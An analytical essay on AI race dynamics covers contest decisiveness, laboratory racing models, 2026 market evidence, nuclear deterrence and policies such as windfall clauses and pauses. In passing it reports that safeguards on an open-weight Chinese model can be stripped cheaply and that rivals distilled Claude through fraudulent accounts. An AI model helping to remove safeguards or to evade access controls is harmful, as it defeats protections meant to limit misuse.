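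Decisiveness also affects whether states should reveal their progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned that public information could make a race more dangerous than private information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and is safer below that.

Public information concentrates the danger in close races, where decisiveness has the greatest effect. When decisiveness (m) falls from 20 to 6, evenly matched states with an enmity of 0.9 raise their safety from 0.11 to 0.37. With private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states that worry about being behind, and they respond much less to the same change. But high decisiveness alone isn't enough to make public information more dangerous than private information, because at a lower enmity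 public information can be safer even in the original model.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, perhaps hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build missiles. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

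If the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, as might happen when both states test it, each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and relies partly on its rival's care. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to safety, the formula for each state's safety level gives a value 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety matters. Sharing the use of a technology can therefore weaken the incentive for care and add a second source of accidents.

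There is little evidence on how decisiveness affects real races. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned what a bomb required. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that they could build a bomb. The United States greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still feared that it could ignite the atmosphere. This behavior fits the model, but greater enmity could also explain it, because the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which made a German victory in the race far more frightening.

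It is also unclear whether a fast takeoff would be more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that states anticipating rapid progress will believe the race is decisive. But they also say decisiveness is high when a technology builds on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. By that standard, a gradual takeoff driven by predictable gains from computing power could be very decisive. Luck might determine which developer makes a sudden breakthrough, in which case extra effort would improve a developer's chances less.

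### What another month of delay is worth

Gan measures decisiveness in months, which makes it easier to compare with takeoff speed. In Gan's model, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research throughout the takeoff. At a share of 50 percent, takeoff lasts 18 months. Cutting the share to 25 percent delays the finish by only about four months, because computing power doubles every six months and a laboratory needs four times as much to do research twice as fast. The delay still helps, because each year of safety research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent.

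At the end, one of the three laboratories wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value, and all three divide the other half equally, so the winner gets four times as much as each of the others. Each month by which a laboratory beats a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. In the baseline, κ is 0.075, and a small lead changes a laboratory's chance of winning only slightly. A laboratory one month ahead of two level rivals has a 35 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A one-year lead raises its chance to 55 percent.

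Even this modest sensitivity has a large effect on speed. Suppose the laboratories are level and one could finish a month sooner. It would receive its reward earlier, which is worth 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate, and its chance of winning would rise by about 1.7 percentage points. If each loser gets 1 and the winner gets 4, a laboratory's average reward is 2, and the extra chance of winning 3 more is worth about 0.05, or 2.5 percent of that average. The total gain from finishing a month sooner is therefore about 2.75 percent.

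The laboratory weighs this against the danger added by its own haste. Because it produces only a third of the industry's hazard, it will hurry unless a month's delay by all three laboratories would reduce the cumulative hazard (the total over the whole takeoff) by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan writes the condition for accepting another month of delay as V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where V is this reduction in cumulative hazard, N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

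| Part of the required reduction | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the reward sooner | r | 0.25 |
| Counting only a third of the added hazard | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Improving the odds of winning the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |

At the baseline, a month's delay by all three laboratories would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. They would not slow down for a smaller benefit. If they chose a common research share to maximize their joint payoff, they would accept another month's delay for any reduction above 0.25 percent, because a shared delay would not affect who won. They would then take 69 months and face a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

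Changing κ while keeping the same prize gives the following results.

| Sensitivity to arrival dates | Chance of the prize with a one-year lead | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 44% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 55% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
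| Double the baseline | 75% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the first row, one laboratory still takes the whole prize, but a lottery that ignores arrival dates picks the winner, so the prize gives no laboratory a reason to hurry. The model reserves 5 percent of the laboratories' computing power for safety. In the last row, they already devote the rest to capability research, so making the contest more decisive would have no further effect.

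Making the prize smaller slows the race about as much as making the contest less sensitive, because the condition for delay contains κ multiplied by π. If the prize is 25 percent of the industry's final value instead of 50 percent, and κ stays at 0.075, capability research falls to 8 percent of computing power and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent, as in the second row.

The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on what else a modeler changes. Coordination would lower the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone would lower it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that amount. If each laboratory first takes full account of the hazard from its own research while still competing for the prize, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and the contest explains only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the 69. Gan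 reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent. The shares differ because a laboratory that counts only a third of its hazard needs a reduction in hazard three times as large to offset any benefit of speed, including a better chance of the prize.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Gan's model assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and that this carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan chose the value of κ that makes this spending an equilibrium, rather than estimating κ from data on AI companies or calculating it from the speed of takeoff. The 7.5 percent a month is therefore what the contest must contribute if those assumptions and the rest of the model are right.

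κ depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by only 1.7 percent, so much weaker competition is enough to explain why laboratories refuse to delay. Gan's formula then gives a κ of about 0.01. A one-year lead over two level rivals would raise a laboratory's chance of winning from 33 to only 36 percent, yet the laboratories would race just as fast. The contest's average share of the extra risk falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, discounting and the neglected hazard are enough to push research above the assumed share without any contest.

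Gan also varied the length of a takeoff at full speed. The table shows the results with κ held at 0.075, along with the value of κ that would make laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research.

| Takeoff at full speed | Research share if κ is 0.075 | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common research share | κ needed for a 50% research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
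| 9 months | 95% | 77% | 9.8% | None works |
| 12 months | 95% | 79% | 7.9% | None works |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% | 5.8% | 0.075 |
| 24 months | 37% | 70% | 4.8% | 0.085 |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% | 3.8% | 0.096 |

Even in the same contest, with κ constant, laboratories devote more of their computing power to capability research when takeoff is faster, because delay does less good. Each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous in a short takeoff, so the added exposure offsets more of the benefit of delay. At a 50 percent research share, an extra month of safety knowledge lowers the cumulative hazard by about 11 percent in both a 9-month and an 18-month takeoff, but the extra month of exposure adds back 6.4 percent in the 9-month takeoff and only 2.6 percent in the 18-month takeoff.

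In the last column, κ rises as takeoff slows only because of how Gan chose it, so the increase doesn't show that a slower takeoff makes the contest more decisive. Delay is more useful in a slow takeoff, so laboratories would need a stronger competitive reason to keep refusing it. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent share an equilibrium. The model cannot reproduce the assumed speed in those cases, but the laboratories still race if κ stays at its baseline value.

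Takeoff speed could determine κ if the contest depended on relative capability. Suppose a laboratory's odds against a rival equal the ratio of their capabilities raised to the power R, as in Tullock's contest, and capability doubles every T months. A lead of L months then multiplies the odds by 2^(RL/T), so κ is about 0.69R/T. With R at 1, Gan's baseline corresponds to a doubling time of about nine months. If capability doubled every month, κ would be nearly ten times as large, and a three-month lead would multiply the odds by 8 instead of 1.25.

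This is the strongest link between a fast takeoff and a decisive contest, but it depends on R. If customers can easily switch between AI models, or a weaker state can still deter a stronger one, R could be small, and even a large capability advantage would not settle the outcome. If R did not depend on takeoff speed, the outcome would be about half as sensitive to a small lead in a 36-month takeoff as in an 18-month one. Laboratories would then race more slowly than in Gan's 36-month calculation, which keeps κ at 0.075, and the probability of catastrophe would be below 66 percent.

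## Evidence on how AI leadership is rewarded today

How much a small lead matters in AI competition depends partly on how easily customers can leave, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found in 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that the company's revenue grew by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that growth then stopped. At the end of November, annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target.

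Part of the reason was GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, but it came out only on November 17, so it can't explain the whole plateau. Rivals were also gaining customers, including Google with its new model, Neon. OpenAI stopped growing but kept most of its income, which one wouldn't expect in a market where the best product takes everything.

### Who earns what

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). That was 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue. OpenAI had dominated at the end of 2023, when it received 39 percent of spending on generative AI, or 69 percent with Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024).

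Other measures give different rankings. Ramp, a business expense company, tracks what American firms pay for AI. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Ramp's data put Anthropic slightly ahead in May 2026, but that OpenAI was catching up by August. Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was catching up. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) describes an August survey that asked companies which platform they mainly use to build AI agents.

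| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI, end of 2023 | 39% (69% with Microsoft) | Not listed separately | 7% |
| American businesses paying through Ramp, May 2026 | 39% | 41% | – |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | 33% | 11% | 24% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 37% | 63% | – |

The rows show that the leader has changed and that several companies can earn large sums at once. Both facts fit continuous payoffs better than a single prize. The rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. The revenue figures are rough because OpenAI does not publish full accounts. Forlini notes that companies calculate annualized revenue by scaling up income from a quarter, a month or even a day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method.

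Investors may favor the leader more than customers do. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Huxiu reported that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since going public is a rare event and a source told Forlini that OpenAI still had $130 billion on its balance sheet. But if investors keep favoring whoever is ahead, the leader can buy more computing power and extend its lead, a cycle RAND's researchers describe.

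### Customers who use a cheaper model

Some companies do not need the best model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a congressional investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

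Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for its models. A weaker competitor can therefore take business from the leaders without earning anything from it, while customers benefit. Most race models exclude this outcome because they assume either that one competitor's loss is another's gain or that more capability always brings more profit.

These prices may not last. The investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found that the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state support. Some of their new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committee chairmen fear a repeat of the Huawei case, in which American carriers bought cheap Chinese network equipment and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. In that case, being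 second could pay well, but only after customers had come to depend on the product.

### Natural monopoly or interchangeable models

Economists disagree about whether this competition can continue. The market for leading AI models may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question with it costs little, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost across them.

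Korinek and Vipra note that spending on computing power for leading models has roughly tripled each year. Unless the market grows as fast, it can support fewer and fewer developers. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose by 1.65 percent in October 2026. At that pace, it would grow by about 22 percent in a year, far short of tripling. One month of data from one company's customers is weak evidence, though, and training costs may not keep tripling.

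Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the world's best model is expensive to train, but matching it six months later is cheap. They argue that performance improves slowly as computing power increases, so a slightly worse model can cost far less, and that algorithms keep getting more efficient. They add that developers now improve models largely by letting them practice on problems with checkable answers, so data from additional users no longer helps a company much.

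Cheaper hardware explains little of the follower's saving. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.1-fold a year while spending has grown about 3.1-fold, which implies that a dollar buys roughly a third more computing power each year. So waiting six months would cut the cost of repeating a training run by only about 13 percent. The rest of the saving has to come from better algorithms, accepting a slightly weaker model, or copying the leader.

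User ratings suggest that the leading models were already close substitutes in 2024. Korinek and Vipra use a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. Its November 2024 scores implied that OpenAI's best model would beat Google's about 55 percent of the time and the fourth-ranked model about 58 percent. By then, 16 laboratories had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all others a year earlier.

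The leaderboard's formula has the same form as Hirshleifer's difference formula, so it can be roughly compared with Gan's model. OpenAI's best model at the time was about 18 months newer than the original GPT-4, and its score implied that it would win 71 percent of comparisons with it. If customers chose suppliers in the same proportions, each month of lead would multiply a developer's odds of winning a customer by about e^0.05. Gan's baseline value of κ is 0.075, so this contest would be about two-thirds as sensitive to arrival dates. Real purchases may depend more on small differences in quality, since a company that wants one supplier might give the whole contract to a model that is only slightly better. The ratings are also based on ordinary requests, on which a stronger model may not do noticeably better.

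When products are nearly identical, sellers undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI models are an unusually pure case. Software that routes requests to different companies' models makes switching easy. Narayanan and Kapur estimate that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that in five years with a 5 percent profit margin, it would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The upper figure is about a quarter of today's world output.

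Companies with low profits today may still expect higher profits later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years before a few survivors became dominant, and that the hope of becoming one of them attracted so many competitors. We therefore can't tell from today's prices whether a company that loses money on every customer is in a permanently competitive market or is accepting losses for a chance at much larger profits.

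Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to escape low margins by selling products that are harder to leave than the models themselves. An AI agent that works with every team in a company would gradually learn how that company operates, and replacing it would be very costly unless the customer could transfer this knowledge to another supplier's agent. Marshall's survey suggests that some products are already harder to leave than others. Of 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools for building agents, 69 percent made them their main platform, compared with 38 percent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The survey was small and measured preference rather than the cost of leaving, but it shows that the company with more revenue can trail in the part of the market where lock-in is most likely.

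### How soon rivals match a new capability

How long a rival takes to catch up is better evidence of a technical lead than market share, because customers also care about price and convenience.

| Capability | First public sign | When a rival matched it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Building complete cyberattack tools without human help | Mythos Preview, an American model, spring 2026 | An open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, September 2026 | About 5 months |
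| General performance of leading models | Various | Best open-weight models | About 6 months, according to Goldstein and Salib |

Mythos Preview's developer was cautious about releasing it and did not put it on general sale, but a rival still matched its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The House committee reports that users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. It concludes that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

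Some of this speed comes from distillation. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's V3 model also repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence because the model could have learned to do this from ChatGPT's answers on public websites. The House committee cites federal investigations that found Chinese developers using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models.

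Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader, but it depends on access to the leader's model. It is a poor way to get ahead because the follower is learning from a model that already exists. If distillation explains most of the catching up, followers could suddenly fall further behind once leaders block it or stop offering their best models to the public. Blocking it would make less difference if followers rely mainly on their own research. Public evidence does not show how much each contributes.

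A lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. Followers now match leaders' capabilities after five months. A five-month lead makes the leader 1.3 times as capable as followers if capability doubles yearly, 3.2 times if it doubles every three months and 32 times if it doubles monthly.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Korinek and Vipra warn that an "intelligence feedback loop", similar to the self-improvement in Bostrom's argument, could undo much of the competition they observed. Their main evidence in 2024 was that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code, but we can infer little about research from that figure.

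By 2026, AI was speeding up research, as Croxton reported, but that alone does not show that the leader gains more than its rivals. Anthropic sells access to its Opus 5.5 model, so other companies can also benefit from it where Anthropic's terms allow. A feedback loop would favor the leader more if companies kept their best research models for internal use.

According to Croxton, some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects it to take longer, and Narayanan and Kapur call a sudden takeoff through self-improvement highly implausible.

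These forecasts are about speed, but Kokotajlo and Davidson's debate showed that the reward for leading depends on whether rivals speed up less than the leader. Suppose a leader is five months of ordinary progress ahead, and AI doubles its research speed but raises its rival's by only half. A year later, the leader has made 24 months of ordinary progress and the rival 18, so the lead has grown from 5 months to 11. At its new speed, the rival would need over seven months to reach the leader's current position, compared with a little over three at the start. If AI had doubled both companies' speed, the lead would still be five months of ordinary progress, and the rival would need two and a half months to cover it. Longer delays between a breakthrough and its imitation would therefore be better evidence for a decisive prize than fast research alone.

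The delays seen in public releases have so far stayed at around four to six months since 2024, even though AI has begun to speed up research. But public releases don't fully show what the leading companies have.

### Why market data may mislead

Market shares reflect competition between the models that companies choose to sell, which may not be their strongest. Mythos Preview, for example, stayed off general sale because of its dangers. A company could therefore be losing customers while it has the best model, or gaining them while it falls behind in research. Delays between public releases are an unreliable measure of a company's lead for the same reason. If a leader uses a finished model internally for six months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equal model five months later, the release dates suggest a five-month lead. The true lead could be as long as 11 months, or much shorter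 if the rival also kept its model internal before release.

A company that withholds its best model gives up interim rewards. It may do so because it expects to gain more from using the model in research than from selling it, or for safety reasons, as with Mythos Preview. An outsider who knows only that the model is not for sale cannot tell which reason applies.

Even complete data on every internal AI system could not distinguish between models of AI competition that differ only in what they predict after some future threshold. Suppose that in one model the leader always gets 60 percent of each year's profits. In another, it gets 60 percent until its AI can automate research, and everything from then on. Both models predict the same division of profits before that threshold. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against the view that the leader already gets everything, which few people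 hold. It counts much less against Bostrom's or Aschenbrenner's view, since both expect the decisive change to come later.

Today's roughly proportional rewards are still useful evidence about how companies behave now. A company has reason to care about these rewards if it expects the threshold to be far away, but not if it expects the threshold next year.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

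There is no market data on military dominance. No country with far better AI than a nuclear-armed rival has fought a war against that rival, so the evidence consists of expert judgments about what such an advantage could achieve.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a detailed skeptical case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent only by destroying nearly all of a rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or by stopping nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

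A first strike is difficult because many things must go right at once. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. If the attacker improves its chance against each weapon to 99.9 percent, the chance that at least one survives is still almost one in ten. A defender can make the task harder with decoys, random movements and more hiding places. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation, so it would have to trust an untested calculation.

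A cyberattack on the command system could disable all the nuclear weapons at once instead of one by one. Fearon expects countries to respond by isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks, and thinks losing communications would disable the weapons only temporarily. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked.

Fearon considers a near-perfect defense even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities or leave them in the sea nearby. An AI that could control people's minds would change this conclusion, but Fearon doubts that anyone can plan sensibly for a technology with no limits.

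If this is right, economic dominance does not give a country military dominance over a nuclear power, as Winter-Levy also argued about North Korea. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

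Another article from the Lowy Institute takes the opposite position, arguing that the advantage of being first to build human-level AI would be so large that mutual deterrence would break down, leaving each side with a reason to deploy an unsafe system before its rival does. This follows if the first side gains lasting supremacy, but the article assumes it would, without showing how the leader would find and destroy the other side's weapons. Aschenbrenner at least proposes means, such as better sensors and robot-built interceptors.

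Fearon's case is more convincing for the next few years than for a long period of rapid progress. Both sides would need time to turn an AI's ideas into equipment, which protects a defender that reacts early. If one side's factories and research became many times faster than the other's, the slower side's decoys and new submarines might arrive too late. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapt, and that adapting could itself be dangerous.

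The military reward also depends on who the rival is. Fearon thinks AI could help a country seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore decide a regional war without giving anyone control of the world. A modeler might reasonably use a winner-take-all payoff for the regional war and a much more divided one for the rivalry between the nuclear powers.

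Governments' beliefs may matter more than the technical facts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that a government could launch the kind of preventive attack Katzke and Futerman fear if it believed its rival's AI would soon be able to disarm a nuclear power, even if no AI could do so.

### Observations that would favor each view

| What to observe | Would favor a single decisive prize | Would favor continuing, divided rewards |
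|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match the leader's best internal model | Lengthens from one generation to the next | Stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Effect of AI on research speed | Much larger at the leading company | Similar at all the main companies |
| Use of the best models | Leaders keep them for research even when release would be safe | Leaders sell them as soon as they can |
| Blocking of distillation | Followers fall far behind | Followers keep up through their own research |
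| Nuclear forces | AI finds submarines and mobile launchers faster than their owners can adapt | Decoys and other countermeasures keep pace |

Much faster research at companies that stay level would support the view that takeoff speed does not determine how the rewards are divided. So would slower research while one company's agents become too costly for customers to replace. Public releases since 2024 resemble the first case, because AI is speeding up research and followers are still only about half a year behind. Only the companies know whether the same is true of their internal models, and each knows only about its own.

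## Policies that change the payoff

Governments can change the reward for leading in AI, for example by spreading the winner's gains or making defeat less harmful. Whether this slows developers down depends on why they are hurrying. A developer that hurries because it fears losing will slow down once losing becomes bearable. These policies will not slow a developer that benefits from fast progress even when its rival keeps up, and it may respond only to a limit on speed or a charge for the danger it creates.

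### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a danger, however large, won't stop a race by itself if it falls equally on everyone.

In Tan's model, two countries are close to deploying AGI, and only one can be first. The leader pays a cost I and gets something worth V if the AGI turns out to be safe, which has probability p. If it is unsafe, each country loses D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

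Leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels when the country compares the two. Leading is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Each country would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 12.5. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if AGI is worth more than 62.5, because the prize must also cover an expected loss of 40 from catastrophe. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each country wants to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling D to 400 raises the top of the region to 112.5 and leaves the bottom at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe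 makes the region larger.

Distrust makes the problem worse. If a country thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, leading lowers its expected loss by 20. In the example, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. This "saviour premium" grows with D, so an accident that convinced everyone of the danger could speed up the race.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if a country waits, its rival will deploy instead, with the same risk. If AGI is worth 50 and it is possible that neither country deploys, a country does better by deploying only if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to deploy. If D is 400, this threshold rises to 62.5 percent, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan accepts that a leader can weigh the danger again if monitoring shows that its rival is far from ready. Near the end of the race,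 however, monitoring could prompt a country that is about to lose to deploy first.

### Giving part of the prize to the loser

Tan's main remedy is to guarantee the follower a share S of the prize. Leading is then better only if (1 − 2S)pV exceeds I, because the leader gives up S and also misses out on the S it would have received as the follower. The table continues the example with D at 200.

| Follower's share | Countries compete to deploy if AGI is worth more than | The leader expects to gain if AGI is worth more than |
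|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 78.1 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 | 112.5 |

The suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches (1 − p)D/[I + 2(1 − p)D], which is 44.4 percent here and approaches one-half as D grows. At that share, the two countries deploy AGI only when doing so raises their combined payoff. But at a slightly smaller share of 40 percent, they still compete to deploy AGI worth little more than half of what would justify the risk.

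Tan also proposes a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. Tan sets the amount at 2D, to cover both countries' losses, and concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But in Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, while under the proposal it would lose the deposit after any uncertified deployment. If confiscation is certain, a deposit equal to the combined expected loss is enough. In the example, this lowers the deposit from 400 to 80. The deposit would still be far too large for a risk of extinction, but it might be affordable for smaller disasters.

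Sharing profits can also help in an endless race with continuous payoffs. Suppose each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's endless model paid 27 percent of its profit to the other. For firms that are nearly level, this would cut the benefit of a firm's own progress (α) from 0.20 to 0.12 and the harm from its rival's progress (β) from 0.10 to 0.02. The strong rivalry in the earlier example would become the weak one, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08. At a hazard of 0.03, the firms would still race, because they profit from racing together and payments between them do not change that. Competition authorities might also treat such payments as collusion. A deposit is easier to adapt, since a company could post one for each new model.

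### A promise to donate the winnings

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profits they make. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 as a way to distribute the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and finds that it could also make a race safer. The winner's donation goes to good causes instead of the loser, but each firm values the donation equally no matter which firm makes it. Firms therefore compete only for the profits that the winner keeps.

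The table applies their formulas to two firms that know each other's capabilities, with enmity set to 0.5 and µ to 2. Each firm values a prize it donates at 60 percent of one it keeps, and a safe win without a clause is worth 1.

| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.578 |
| Half | 15% | 0.575 |
| 90% | 4% | 0.591 |
| All | 0% | 0.600 |

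The firms do better by pledging everything than by pledging half. With a full pledge, neither firm gains by winning, so both choose complete safety and are certain of a payoff of 0.6. A half pledge costs them money but leaves much of the danger.

Firms should be more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. If enmity and µ are both 1, the risk without a clause is 67 percent, and firms would accept a full pledge even if they valued donations at only 17 percent of the prize. This is compatible with Tan's finding that a worse catastrophe deters nobody, because danger may give all competitors a strong reason to accept an agreement that binds everyone even if it gives none of them a reason to hold back alone.

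Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed, so nobody loses by signing first. They also find that a firm usually has no reason to withdraw when it learns it is ahead. For example, a leader that would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6 could pledge 53 percent of the prize. Its rival would then have less reason to overtake it, so the leader could be completely safe, and its payoff would rise from 0.60 to 0.79. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe already would gain nothing by signing.

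The harder problem is enforcing the agreement after the race, when the winner would prefer to keep everything. Bova and colleagues note that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and they leave clauses between countries to future research. Tan describes prize sharing as a treaty, but in Tan's model the winner dominates its rival militarily and economically, so nobody could force it to share. Countries would have to hand over something valuable, such as shares in AI companies, before the outcome was clear, and keep it where the eventual winner couldn't take it back. In the AI Futures Project's fictional bargain, the parties instead build an AI to enforce the deal before any of them is strong enough to break it.

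A promise to share profits is easier to enforce if the race never ends, because a leader that breaks it still needs customers and trading partners the next year. But a clause that applies only to extreme profits might never take effect, so developers would need to share ordinary profits instead.

### When pausing serves a state's own interest

A smaller advantage for the winner can also make a pause more attractive. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for states to choose to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win later with a safe system, but is less likely to. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

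A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference formula, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table gives the formulas' results for two evenly matched states.

| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when C is above |
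|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first row, a state will join a mutual pause if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does. The threshold for pausing alone is much higher because the rival still wins 82 percent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 percent.

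Leaving the loser with 30 percent of the value of victory halves the threshold for a mutual pause. Doubling the uncertainty also halves it, by making the contest less decisive. A gap in strength between the states makes agreement harder. With the values in the first row, suppose one state has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will join a pause if C is above 0.4, but its weaker rival will join only if C is above 2.8.

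The prospect of a worse catastrophe encourages restraint in Roussel and colleagues' model because a state that pauses might win with a safe system. It has no such effect in Tan's model, where both countries are ready to deploy equally dangerous systems, so neither makes the world safer by letting the other go first.

States can reduce the winner's advantage without an agreement that someone would have to enforce. The measures Fearon described for protecting nuclear forces, such as isolating their command systems, would make losing the race less serious for the state that adopts them, so its rival would gain less by winning.

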